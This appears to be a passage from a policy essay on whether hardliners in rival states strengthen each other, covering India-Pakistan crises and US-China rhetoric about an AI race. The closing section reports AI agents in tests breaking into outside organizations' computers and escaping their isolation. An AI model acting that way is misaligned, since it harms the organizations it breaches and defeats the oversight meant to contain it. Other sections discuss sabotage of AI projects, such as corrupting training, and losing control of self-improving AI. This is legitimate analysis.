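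Munir has pointed to India to explain how the army uses its authority. At a meeting of his commanders after the fighting, he said that India had suffered a "manifest defeat" and was now working through proxies inside Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Pakistan army chief accuses India of pushing 'nefarious agenda' after border conflict*. In May 2026, on the first anniversary of the conflict, he called it a "battle between two ideologies". ETV Bharat's *Pak Army Chief Terms Last Year’s Conflict With India* (2026) reports that he listed new submarines, fighter aircraft and a Rocket Force, and announced a new joint headquarters to prepare for the kind of war Pakistan believes India is trying to impose.

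Indian commentators, in turn, cite Pakistan's build-up. Hindustan Times' *Pakistan’s military build-up and the strategic test facing India* (2026) argues that India still has the military advantage but will need sustained modernization to keep it. India was also reorganizing its forces into joint commands in 2026, but it had been planning this since before 2025, so Pakistan's new command can't be the cause. In NewsX's *Pakistan’s Asim Munir Issues Fresh Threat To India* (2026), Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai says that India watched Munir "promoting himself" with "some kind of amusement", so Indian officers have not treated his rise only as a danger.

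By August 2026, Hindustan Times' *Field Marshal Munir and the Pakistan Paradox* (2026) called Munir Pakistan's de facto leader. It credited the powerful military with giving the country global influence, so he benefits from more than the rivalry with India. He still held both posts on 1 December, when he met the head of Russia's general staff in Moscow, according to Daily Pakistan's *Field Marshal Asim Munir, Russian military chief discuss defence cooperation* (2026).

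### An army and an electorate

Pakistani generals can use a threat from India to gain higher rank, legal powers and longer terms without asking voters. Elections cannot take these gains away, so they last into the next crisis. The army can also gain from a crisis that goes badly, as it did in 1999.

India's hardliners have to win elections. Gupta and Shrimankar call national security a "bridging issue" for the BJP, because it attracts new voters without annoying the party's core supporters. A more moderate line on Hindu nationalism might attract some of the same new voters, but the party would lose others. The BJP can also portray anyone who disagrees about Pakistan as helping the enemy. These advantages depend on timing. The BJP government launched strikes across the Line of Control in September 2016, but according to The Quint, the party's vote share was below its 2014 level in every state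 election from then until early 2019, except in the north-east. 2014 was an unusually good year for the party, which makes it a demanding comparison.

India has not held a general election since the fighting of 2025, and the next is not due until 2029. The opposition supported the strikes, so Modi did not defeat a dovish alternative by ordering them. So far, there is much better evidence that the conflict helped Munir than that it helped the BJP.

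### Attacks, Kashmir and rhetoric

Many Indians would say that militant attacks drive Indian policy, not hardliners' speeches. India's responses in April and May 2025 support this view. When Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, called Kashmir his country's "jugular vein", an Indian spokesman responded with a joke. Six days after the speech, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India then suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had survived several wars, and later bombed Pakistan.

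Attacks only partly explain India's responses. The most recent large attack came on 10 November 2025, when a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi, killing at least 13 people. Indian police linked suspects to Jaish-e-Mohammad.

| Attack | People killed | Party leading India's government | India's military response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2001 | 9 | BJP | Mobilization, no strike |
| Mumbai, 2008 | 166 | Congress | No strike |
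| Uri army base, 2016 | 19 | BJP | Raids across the Line of Control |
| Pulwama, 2019 | 40 | BJP | Air strike inside Pakistan |
| Pahalgam, 2025 | 26 | BJP | Strikes on nine sites, then on air bases |
| Delhi, 2025 | At least 13 | BJP | No strike |

Neither the number of deaths nor the party in power explains by itself how hard India responded. Its strongest response did not follow Mumbai, the deadliest attack, and a BJP government held back in 2001. Between 2008 and May 2025, India's responses grew even though the later attacks killed fewer people than Mumbai had. Indian officials may have concluded that restraint had not stopped the attacks, which is the deterrence model's explanation. They also had better missiles and drones. Or each strike may have made a milder response harder to defend to voters, which is closer to the loop. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and none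 of them easily explains why India did not strike Pakistan after the Delhi explosion in the last row. The government had called the explosion terrorism, and Modi had promised to answer any terrorist attack.

Attacks continued after India's strikes of 2016 and 2019, as they had when India showed restraint. Supporters of force can reply that there would have been more attacks without the strikes, but there is no way to test that claim.

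Even if attacks matter more than rhetoric, hardliners in the two countries could still be strengthening each other if Pakistani officers help organize the attacks. The attacks would then be the work of hardliners, and more effective than their speeches. India says Pakistani officers do help. Pakistan denies it and accuses India of helping insurgents carry out attacks in Pakistan, which India denies. How closely Pakistan's army controls each militant group is therefore the most important thing to know about this rivalry, but outsiders know little about it.

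India and Pakistan first fought over Kashmir in 1947, decades before the BJP existed, and they would have a serious quarrel even if both had moderate governments. But both countries have claimed Kashmir through calm years and violent ones, so the claim alone doesn't explain when policy hardens. Changes within Kashmir, such as the end of its autonomy in 2019, may explain more.

### Why the crises stop

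India and Pakistan have not fought the much larger war that would be expected by now if their hardliners simply strengthened each other. Both governments tried to contain the 2019 crisis. A Pakistani official said the country's air force had deliberately hit open ground, and an Indian official said nobody had died there. Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot within days, which Khan called "a gesture of peace". The fighting in 2025 was heavier but lasted four days.

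Nuclear weapons and American pressure probably explain much of this restraint. Uncertainty about who won may also help. In 2025 both governments could tell their citizens they had succeeded, which made it easier to stop fighting. But a general who claims victory has little reason to tell the public that another war would be a mistake.

Hardliners have made some of the ceasefires. Musharraf, who had planned Kargil, agreed with Vajpayee's government in 2003 to stop firing across the Line of Control, then tried for several years to negotiate a settlement on Kashmir. The army, which could block a civilian's peace policy, was less likely to block its own chief's. This fits Schultz's argument that hawks face less risk at home when they offer peace, and it means Munir's power could make a settlement easier if he ever wanted one.

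In June 2026, Sidharth Singh reported in *What’s Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* that an unofficial channel between India and Pakistan had quietly reopened. But that same month, Bhatnagar, a scholar at the University of New South Wales, blamed "reinforced rhetoric" and changing geopolitics for the continued lack of trust, and the Pakistani minister Musadik Malik threatened to "cut off those hands" that tried to stop his country's share of the Indus waters.

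In November Malik became the first Pakistani federal minister to visit India since the fighting, when he came to Delhi for a cultural forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body. The New Indian Express' *Culture comes to the security club* reports that India had to invite every member state and had addressed the invitation to a different minister. Malik said he hoped relations would improve and that he would discuss the water treaty if India invited Pakistan to talks. NDTV's *Absolutely No Change* (2026) reports that Jaiswal said there was "absolutely no change" in India's position. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, put the responsibility for talks on India.

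There was no firing across the border that month, but the two governments had not returned to their earlier policies. According to Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước nước sông*, a Vietnamese report from Delhi, Pakistan objected that India was speeding up work on dams on the upper Indus and had stopped sharing river data. Pakistan has said it would treat any attempt to stop the water as an act of war.

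## Do American and Chinese advocates of an AI race cite each other?

The United States and China have not fought over artificial intelligence, so their hardliners can strengthen each other on this issue only through plans, speeches, budgets and trade controls. Americans who want to move faster have cited Chinese plans and products for almost a decade. There is much less evidence that Chinese hardliners have used American talk of a race in the same way.

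Speakers also disagree about what the race is for. Some mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Others mean a race for sales, weapons or influence over technical standards.

### From a board game to a national plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Commentators often call the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. That October the White House published two reports on AI. One noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo.

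In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and said the major developed countries were treating it as a way to protect their national security. Chinese planners therefore cited foreign conduct as a reason to act. But neither a Go match nor a research strategy is a threat, and the American reports came from officials who were not hardliners towards China.

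American fears of losing an AI race date from the Chinese plan, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The article draws on research its author did with collaborators including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge scholar and critic of the race idea. Soon after the plan appeared, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic comparing the new contest with the space race.

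Technology companies almost immediately used the plan to argue against regulation at home. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about the misuse of its users' data, he warned that if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that such rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that it reflected real changes, including China's announcement of its ambitions.

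### Budgets and chips

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, said China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern all Americans. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

The commission got part of what it wanted. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was one of several officials who helped prepare the controls.

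This is the clearest case in which Americans cited China, moved into positions of influence and hardened policy. It does not show that they exaggerated, because advanced chips have military uses, and a government that did not think of AI as a race might also have wanted to keep them from a rival's army.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

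Seven years later, in November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American version, a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The original Manhattan Project is also a warning, because it began partly from fear of a German atomic bomb and the United States completed it after Germany had surrendered without one.

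The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could work through problems in steps and that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in one day. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had rescinded the order on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using the model to argue for a decision that Trump had already made.

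DeepSeek was itself reacting to an American company, though not to an American threat. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that OpenAI kept its methods secret, but that competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Companies can speed each other up in this way without giving hardliners on either side a new argument.

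The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Its first line says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. Yet Dodge and Hochberg (2026) complain in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, that the plan mentions China only twice and ignores Beijing's political aims. Their complaint goes too far, because one section of the plan is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies. But the plan presents the race mostly as a matter of industry and exports.

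Trump has continued to use this language. In September 2026, while arguing that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI, he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### One race, opposite policies

If citing the rival always served hardliners, Americans who cited China would ask for roughly the same things. They don't.

| Who cited China or the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Scale AI and Palantir, two Pentagon contractors | A larger military budget for AI |
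| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports |
| David Sacks, May 2025 | Chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More data centres, more government customers and weaker copyright limits on training data |
| A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | The defeat of a Californian bill requiring safety tests |

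Most of these examples come from Transformer, but the one about the Gulf states comes from *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. OpenAI's submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said it was an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

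People can believe in the race without being hardliners. Nvidia, for example, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and David Sacks has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to make its own. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. This was a concession to China after a year of talk about dominance, though it also earned money for an American company.

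Many companies that cite China want something from their own government rather than action against Beijing. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, lists antitrust law, privacy law and industrial policy as areas where those companies have cited the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies cite national security to argue against domestic regulation. Announcing a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has gone further, saying the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

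The argument does not always persuade politicians. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Californian bill in September 2024, but his stated objection was that it regulated AI models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. In 2025 lobbyists told Congress that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was essential to the race with China, and advertisements for the ban said "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Many of those who voted against it were China hawks, who evidently did not accept that being tough on Beijing meant being lenient with technology companies.

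The motives of the race's critics deserve the same scrutiny. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks that helped shape Biden's policy. Its article criticizes those think tanks anyway, and concedes that some people who warn about China are sincere.

### What Chinese officials say about the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that strong versions of the race story come "nearly exclusively" from the West. On this view, the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

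China's civilian plans support his view. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. A state project to build AGI would probably require pooling the country's computing power, which Beijing has not done. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

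But one wouldn't expect plans for economic development to contain hostile language about the United States. China's 2019 defence white paper comes closer to the American documents. It says that the United States is pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology, and discusses the military use of AI in the same part. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China had to master advanced chips and basic software itself. The American export controls had given him good reason to say so, but Chinese planners had wanted such independence long before the controls.

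Chinese calls for an AI race may be harder to find than American ones without being rarer. American companies and legislators make their case in public and in English, while much of the argument in China takes place inside the party, the ministries and the army. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the arms-race framing as an argument against regulation in both countries, although it concentrates on the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right that Chinese race rhetoric is scarcer, but confirming it would require counting such statements in Chinese military journals, party speeches and companies' requests for state support.

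Beijing publicly responded to the American plan "Winning the Race" by calling for cooperation. Within days, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Li was competing with Washington for influence, but he did not cite the American plan as a reason for China to race.

Samm Sacks, who attended the same conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line on "global dominance", saying it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This comes closer to showing the loop and fits Kennedy's remark about hard-liners, since moderates in one country lose ground because of what officials say in the other. But it is one unnamed person's complaint, reported by an American who shares the concern, and it includes no example of anyone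 in China who gained or of a safety rule that China dropped.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the language of a race encourages officials to read even precautionary measures as offensive moves, and that this can become self-reinforcing over time. A malfunctioning AI system could also look like a deliberate attack and leave officials little time to find out whether it was one. Xiao's account closely resembles Jervis's spiral model, and neither depends on hardliners. The account is general and gives no example of a Chinese official who won an argument by quoting an American.

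Trade controls may matter more than words. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead China to seek leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan, and China's response leads to more controls. If the United States has stopped selling chips to China, a Chinese official can argue for making them at home without quoting a speech about dominance.

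### Do race messages change what people want?

In June 2026, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Yet at the start of that year, American firms controlled roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent.

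Fear that China is ahead does not seem to explain which Americans want their country to lead in AI. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to think China was ahead (30 against 43 per cent) but more likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (54 against 34 per cent). Among all adults, 43 per cent considered leadership that important. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, the research organization RAND found that people who knew AI better cared more about leading.

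Voters can want to lead in AI and also want strict rules. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might hand the lead to China. In an earlier poll by the same firm, a majority also supported slowing China's progress. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found 59 to 78 per cent support for eight forms of government oversight. National-security testing had the least support, but this doesn't show that security language puts people off, because the questions described different policies.

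These polls suggest that the race argument persuades legislators more than voters, though some of the groups that commissioned them have an interest in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists who want protection from AI companies. A poll question also cannot reproduce the effect of a campaign in which one party spends months accusing the other of surrendering to Beijing.

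GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a 2019 report on American opinion, describes an experiment that showed different people different messages. GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, first told all respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short news article. In one version, a National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two versions, one quoting Elon Musk and the other the physicist Stephen Hawking, warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.

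The official's message about staying ahead changed little. The version with Musk reduced support for more military investment in AI, by 27 per cent according to GovAI. The version with Hawking had no clear effect, although its warning was much the same. The researchers tested three messages on two questions, which gave them six chances of finding an effect. If none of the messages worked and the six tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold about a quarter of the time, so the Musk result is suggestive at best.

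The experiment also can't show the effect of talk of a race by itself, because every respondent had read that a race was beginning. Their views may have changed little when an official repeated the idea. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and cooperating with China, and many saw no conflict between the two.

Evidence on Chinese opinion is even more limited. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and that people in all seven preferred safety to innovation. In a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, described by the Jamestown Foundation, more students supported government regulation than opposed it, and they leaned towards cooperating with the United States on safety. Neither survey shows whether reading an American speech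 about dominance would change these views. Experiments in China by Dafoe, Weiss and colleagues on reactions to foreign provocations suggest that it might for some people, but those experiments were not about AI.

### Is there a race to win?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, think the race metaphor fails because AI has no finish line. A country that got ahead would have to keep working to stay ahead, and its discoveries would leak to its rival through published papers, copied models, departing staff and spies. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling it. They also fear that belief in the race could make it real, since each side would see the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent and as "fresh evidence that the competition is real".

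Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, also doubts that there is a single finish line, but he takes the competition seriously. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he describes several contests over the best models, computing power, international standards and the use of AI in machines such as robots and weapons. The United States could lead in some and China in others. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three, even though Washington was tightening its chip controls. If so, the lead that race advocates hope for may be too brief to be decisive.

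Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the argument has a weak point, because an AI that could improve itself might turn a small lead into an enormous one. They expect limits on chips, factories and electricity to slow such a system, but nobody can be sure. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a decisive lead more seriously but still oppose racing. They argue that at most one country could win, that a losing country might start a war to avoid defeat, and that a country that rushed might lose control of what it built. The same fear of a decisive lead underlies MAIM, a proposal that states deter one another from seeking such a lead by threatening sabotage. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into trying.

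Dodge and Hochberg reject the idea that Americans could provoke such a contest by talking about it. They argue that the two governments want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means of achieving them. They write that China is preparing to invade Taiwan and has a long record of evading agreements. They also cite Anthropic's report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its AI in 2025 to attack about thirty organizations and broke into roughly four. They see Li's governance plan as an attempt to slow the United States down while China caught up. In their view, a treaty would bind only the side that obeyed it, because inspectors can't count AI models as they count missiles. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips and move as fast as it can.

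The hacking is better evidence of a threat than any speech, but it doesn't establish that China would cheat on every agreement. Dodge and Hochberg infer that mainly from China's conduct in trade and from the history of German and Soviet arms control. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote most of the section that contains these recent events.) Their reasoning also implies that China has a motive to accept some limits, because a country that is behind may sincerely want everyone to slow down, even if for selfish reasons.

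The order of events supports each side on a different point. China announced its aim of leading the world in AI before American officials began to speak regularly of a race, so American rhetoric did not create that ambition. But by March 2026, after nine years of American warnings about Chinese dominance, China had not published a plan to race to AGI. If the warnings are meant to describe what China is already doing, either the plan is secret or the warnings are wrong about China's goal. If talk of a race quickly caused one, China's plans should by now look more like America's.

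### Where the chain breaks

The first of the loop's four links is weak if China is the first state and the United States the second. China's 2017 plan and DeepSeek's model alarmed Americans, but neither was a threat, and DeepSeek's engineers were not hardliners in any useful sense. China's military build-up and cyberattacks fit the first link better.

The evidence is clearest for the second link. American officials, legislators and companies have cited China by name since at least 2018, and some of them gained contracts, budgets and posts. Many wanted profit or lighter regulation, not a harder line towards Beijing, so only some of these gains went to hardliners. The third link was strong in October 2022, when the United States cut off China's access to advanced chips. It has been weaker since, because Trump relaxed some of the controls while his officials talked of dominance.

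The record does not show the fourth link. Evidence for it would be a Chinese official or general who cited American race talk or the chip controls and then won money, a post or an argument he would otherwise have lost. The complaint in Shanghai suggests that this could happen, and Chinese archives or well-placed witnesses may one day show that it did. For now, the documents are much stronger evidence that Americans use China against one another than that hardliners in the two countries help each other.

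## What would strengthen or weaken such a loop over AI?

Chinese hardliners want China to develop AI faster. American talk of a race can help them only if racing is a strategic complement, meaning that one state's speed-up makes the other more inclined to speed up. If a faster America gave China a reason to hold back, hardliners who quoted American speeches would weaken their own case.

### When one state's speed makes the other speed up

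In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) compare what a state gains by racing under different beliefs. They start with the beliefs of people who want to race, then change one at a time. Higher numbers are better for the state.

| What the state believes | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first to build AGI can dominate the others | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
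| Also, a race is very dangerous even for the winner | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Also, coming first may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Also, the two states can gain by cooperating | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If the state holds only the first belief, it does best to race whatever its rival does. It gains more from racing if the rival races too (2 instead of 1), so the two states' choices are complements. But because the state would race either way, its hardliners don't need to persuade it to.

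A state that holds all four beliefs should race if its rival does and hold back if its rival holds back, like Rousseau's hunters. With these numbers, it should race only if it puts the chance that its rival is racing above two-thirds, so a hardliner who raised that estimate from 60 to 70 per cent would change the policy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters much, and that racing stops being the dominant choice once leaders doubt that coming first brings dominance. The second claim is true only in a narrow sense, because racing in the third row is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Their case for restraint thus depends on the gains from cooperation, such as joint safety research and limits that both sides can enforce.

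Racing could also be a strategic substitute. If leaders think that a race between two hurried states would probably end in a catastrophe worse than defeat, the value of "both race" in the first row falls below 0. Each state then wants to race alone but does best to hold back if the other is sure to race, as in the game of chicken. In that case, American talk of dominance would discourage China from racing. A government that relied on this would have to be very confident that its rival feared the same catastrophe.

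### Would the winner keep its lead?

How much a state gains by racing alone, and how much it loses if only its rival races, depend mainly on whether the first state to build very powerful AI would gain a lasting advantage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think it could. They expect AI companies to reach a stage of "recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

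In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months might be enough once recursion begins.

But a slight lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state might need far better AI than its rival, and that the rival could prevent this by stealing the leader's models. On a five-level scale of security, they place AI companies at level two or three, while only level five would stop a determined state. They add that very fast recursion would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

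In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, part of a RAND project, Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to test an AI's discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products. If so, no country could come to dominate the others in a single moment.

The loop depends more on what leaders believe than on who is right. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Some American politicians are more anxious. In *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (June 2026), Quaggin reported such fears from Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks.

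Leaders who believe a lead would last need less suspicion of their rival to justify racing. Suppose they hold all four beliefs in the table but value defeat at −3 instead of 0, because they expect it to be permanent. They should then race if they think the chance that the rival is racing is above one-third, rather than two-thirds, so hardliners would need much less evidence to win the argument.

### What each side can see

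A state that could see its rival holding back would have less reason to race. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but software improvements are not. American officials are also unsure what Chinese leaders believe. According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the intelligence agencies in September 2026 to assess how well Xi Jinping and the party understand AI's risks.

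Transparency can inflame a rivalry as well as calm it. A government that saw its rival was about to begin recursion would have a reason to hurry or to attack. Inspections can also reveal secrets. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) reported that former American officials favoured AI talks partly because Washington would learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect may persuade American hawks to accept talks, but it also gives Chinese hawks a reason to refuse them.

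### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to deter each other from seeking a lasting lead in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had led the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

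MAIM concerns superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task. A state that built it could dominate its rivals, but would endanger everyone if it lost control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals would sabotage the project before either could happen, perhaps by secretly corrupting the training of a model or, as a last resort, by destroying data centres. A state that expected this would not try to build superintelligence alone.

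They think states already have these incentives and could make the resulting balance safer. Governments would tell each other which projects might provoke sabotage, starting with recursion, and agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe. Governments would also avoid heavily protecting their AI projects against attack and let others verify what they were doing.

MAIM depends on being able to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Mazarr considers MAIM a reversal of the logic that kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

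### How a threat of sabotage might restrain a rival

Sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. In the first row of the table, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If a wrecked project is worth nothing, the two are equal when sabotage has a one-in-four chance of success. If the chance is higher, a state does better to hold back as long as its rival does too.

The threat might also help moderates in the target state, who could argue that a crash programme would waste money because the rival would wreck it. Western firmness in Berlin and Korea seems to have helped Malenkov in a similar way.

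In an earlier critique, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, including Mazarr, objected that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival wreck it, so it might take the risk of continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even then. A state that had to defend its data centres would have less to spend on research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved the worst sabotage for recursion. They also think states would accept inspections more readily if they could enforce an agreement by disabling projects that broke it.

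### How it might help the rival's hardliners

The same threat gives the target state reasons to hide its work, protect it and finish early. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival could strike would be able to prevent the attack, so speed would be the best defence. He also asked ChatGPT to summarise his argument, and he quotes with approval its statement that threats of disruption may encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability".

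The published debate treats each state mainly as a single actor, but a threat from one state could help hardliners inside the other. Suppose the United States announced that it might sabotage Chinese AI projects. A Chinese general who wanted to move data centres underground could quote the announcement, and would not need to exaggerate the threat because it was official policy. A moderate who wanted to let in American inspectors would have to explain why he was giving the enemy a list of targets.

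Hendrycks and Khoja describe the threat of sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They argue that a rival that hardened its projects, ignored milder sabotage and refused to negotiate would amply confirm its belligerent intentions. But a frightened state might do the same. A government might start by seeing a 30 per cent chance that its rival is bent on dominance. If every state bent on dominance would harden its projects after a threat of sabotage, and four out of five frightened states would too, Kydd's reasoning implies that hardening should raise that estimate only to 35 per cent. A government that overlooked the effect of its own threat would be far more alarmed.

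Experts disagree on whether hardening AI systems against attack is dangerous. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and protect its AI systems so that nobody is tempted to attack them, and to promise not to attack China's. If Washington took his advice, Chinese planners who shared Hendrycks and Khoja's view that hardening is dangerous might take it as a reason to doubt the promise.

MAIM also requires governments to know what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says each side would need enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, but that governments could improve both. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better computer security could make quiet sabotage impossible and leave only missiles,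 which a state might fire at the wrong data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM.

No direct evidence from AI shows which effect would be stronger. Iran, the comparison Hendrycks and Khoja chose, offers some support to both sides, since a nuclear deal followed the first sabotage campaign and higher enrichment followed a later one. If AI follows the same pattern, the effect of a threat will depend on whether moderates can point to benefits from their restraint when the threat comes.

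### Dangers that both states share

Hardliners lose some of their arguments if the main danger does not come from the rival. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organization METR reported the next month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

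Some American politicians have used this danger to argue for working with China. Representative James Walkinshaw said in November that the Chinese Communist Party does not want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). Khanna wrote to Chinese companies that neither country wins if people lose control of AI.

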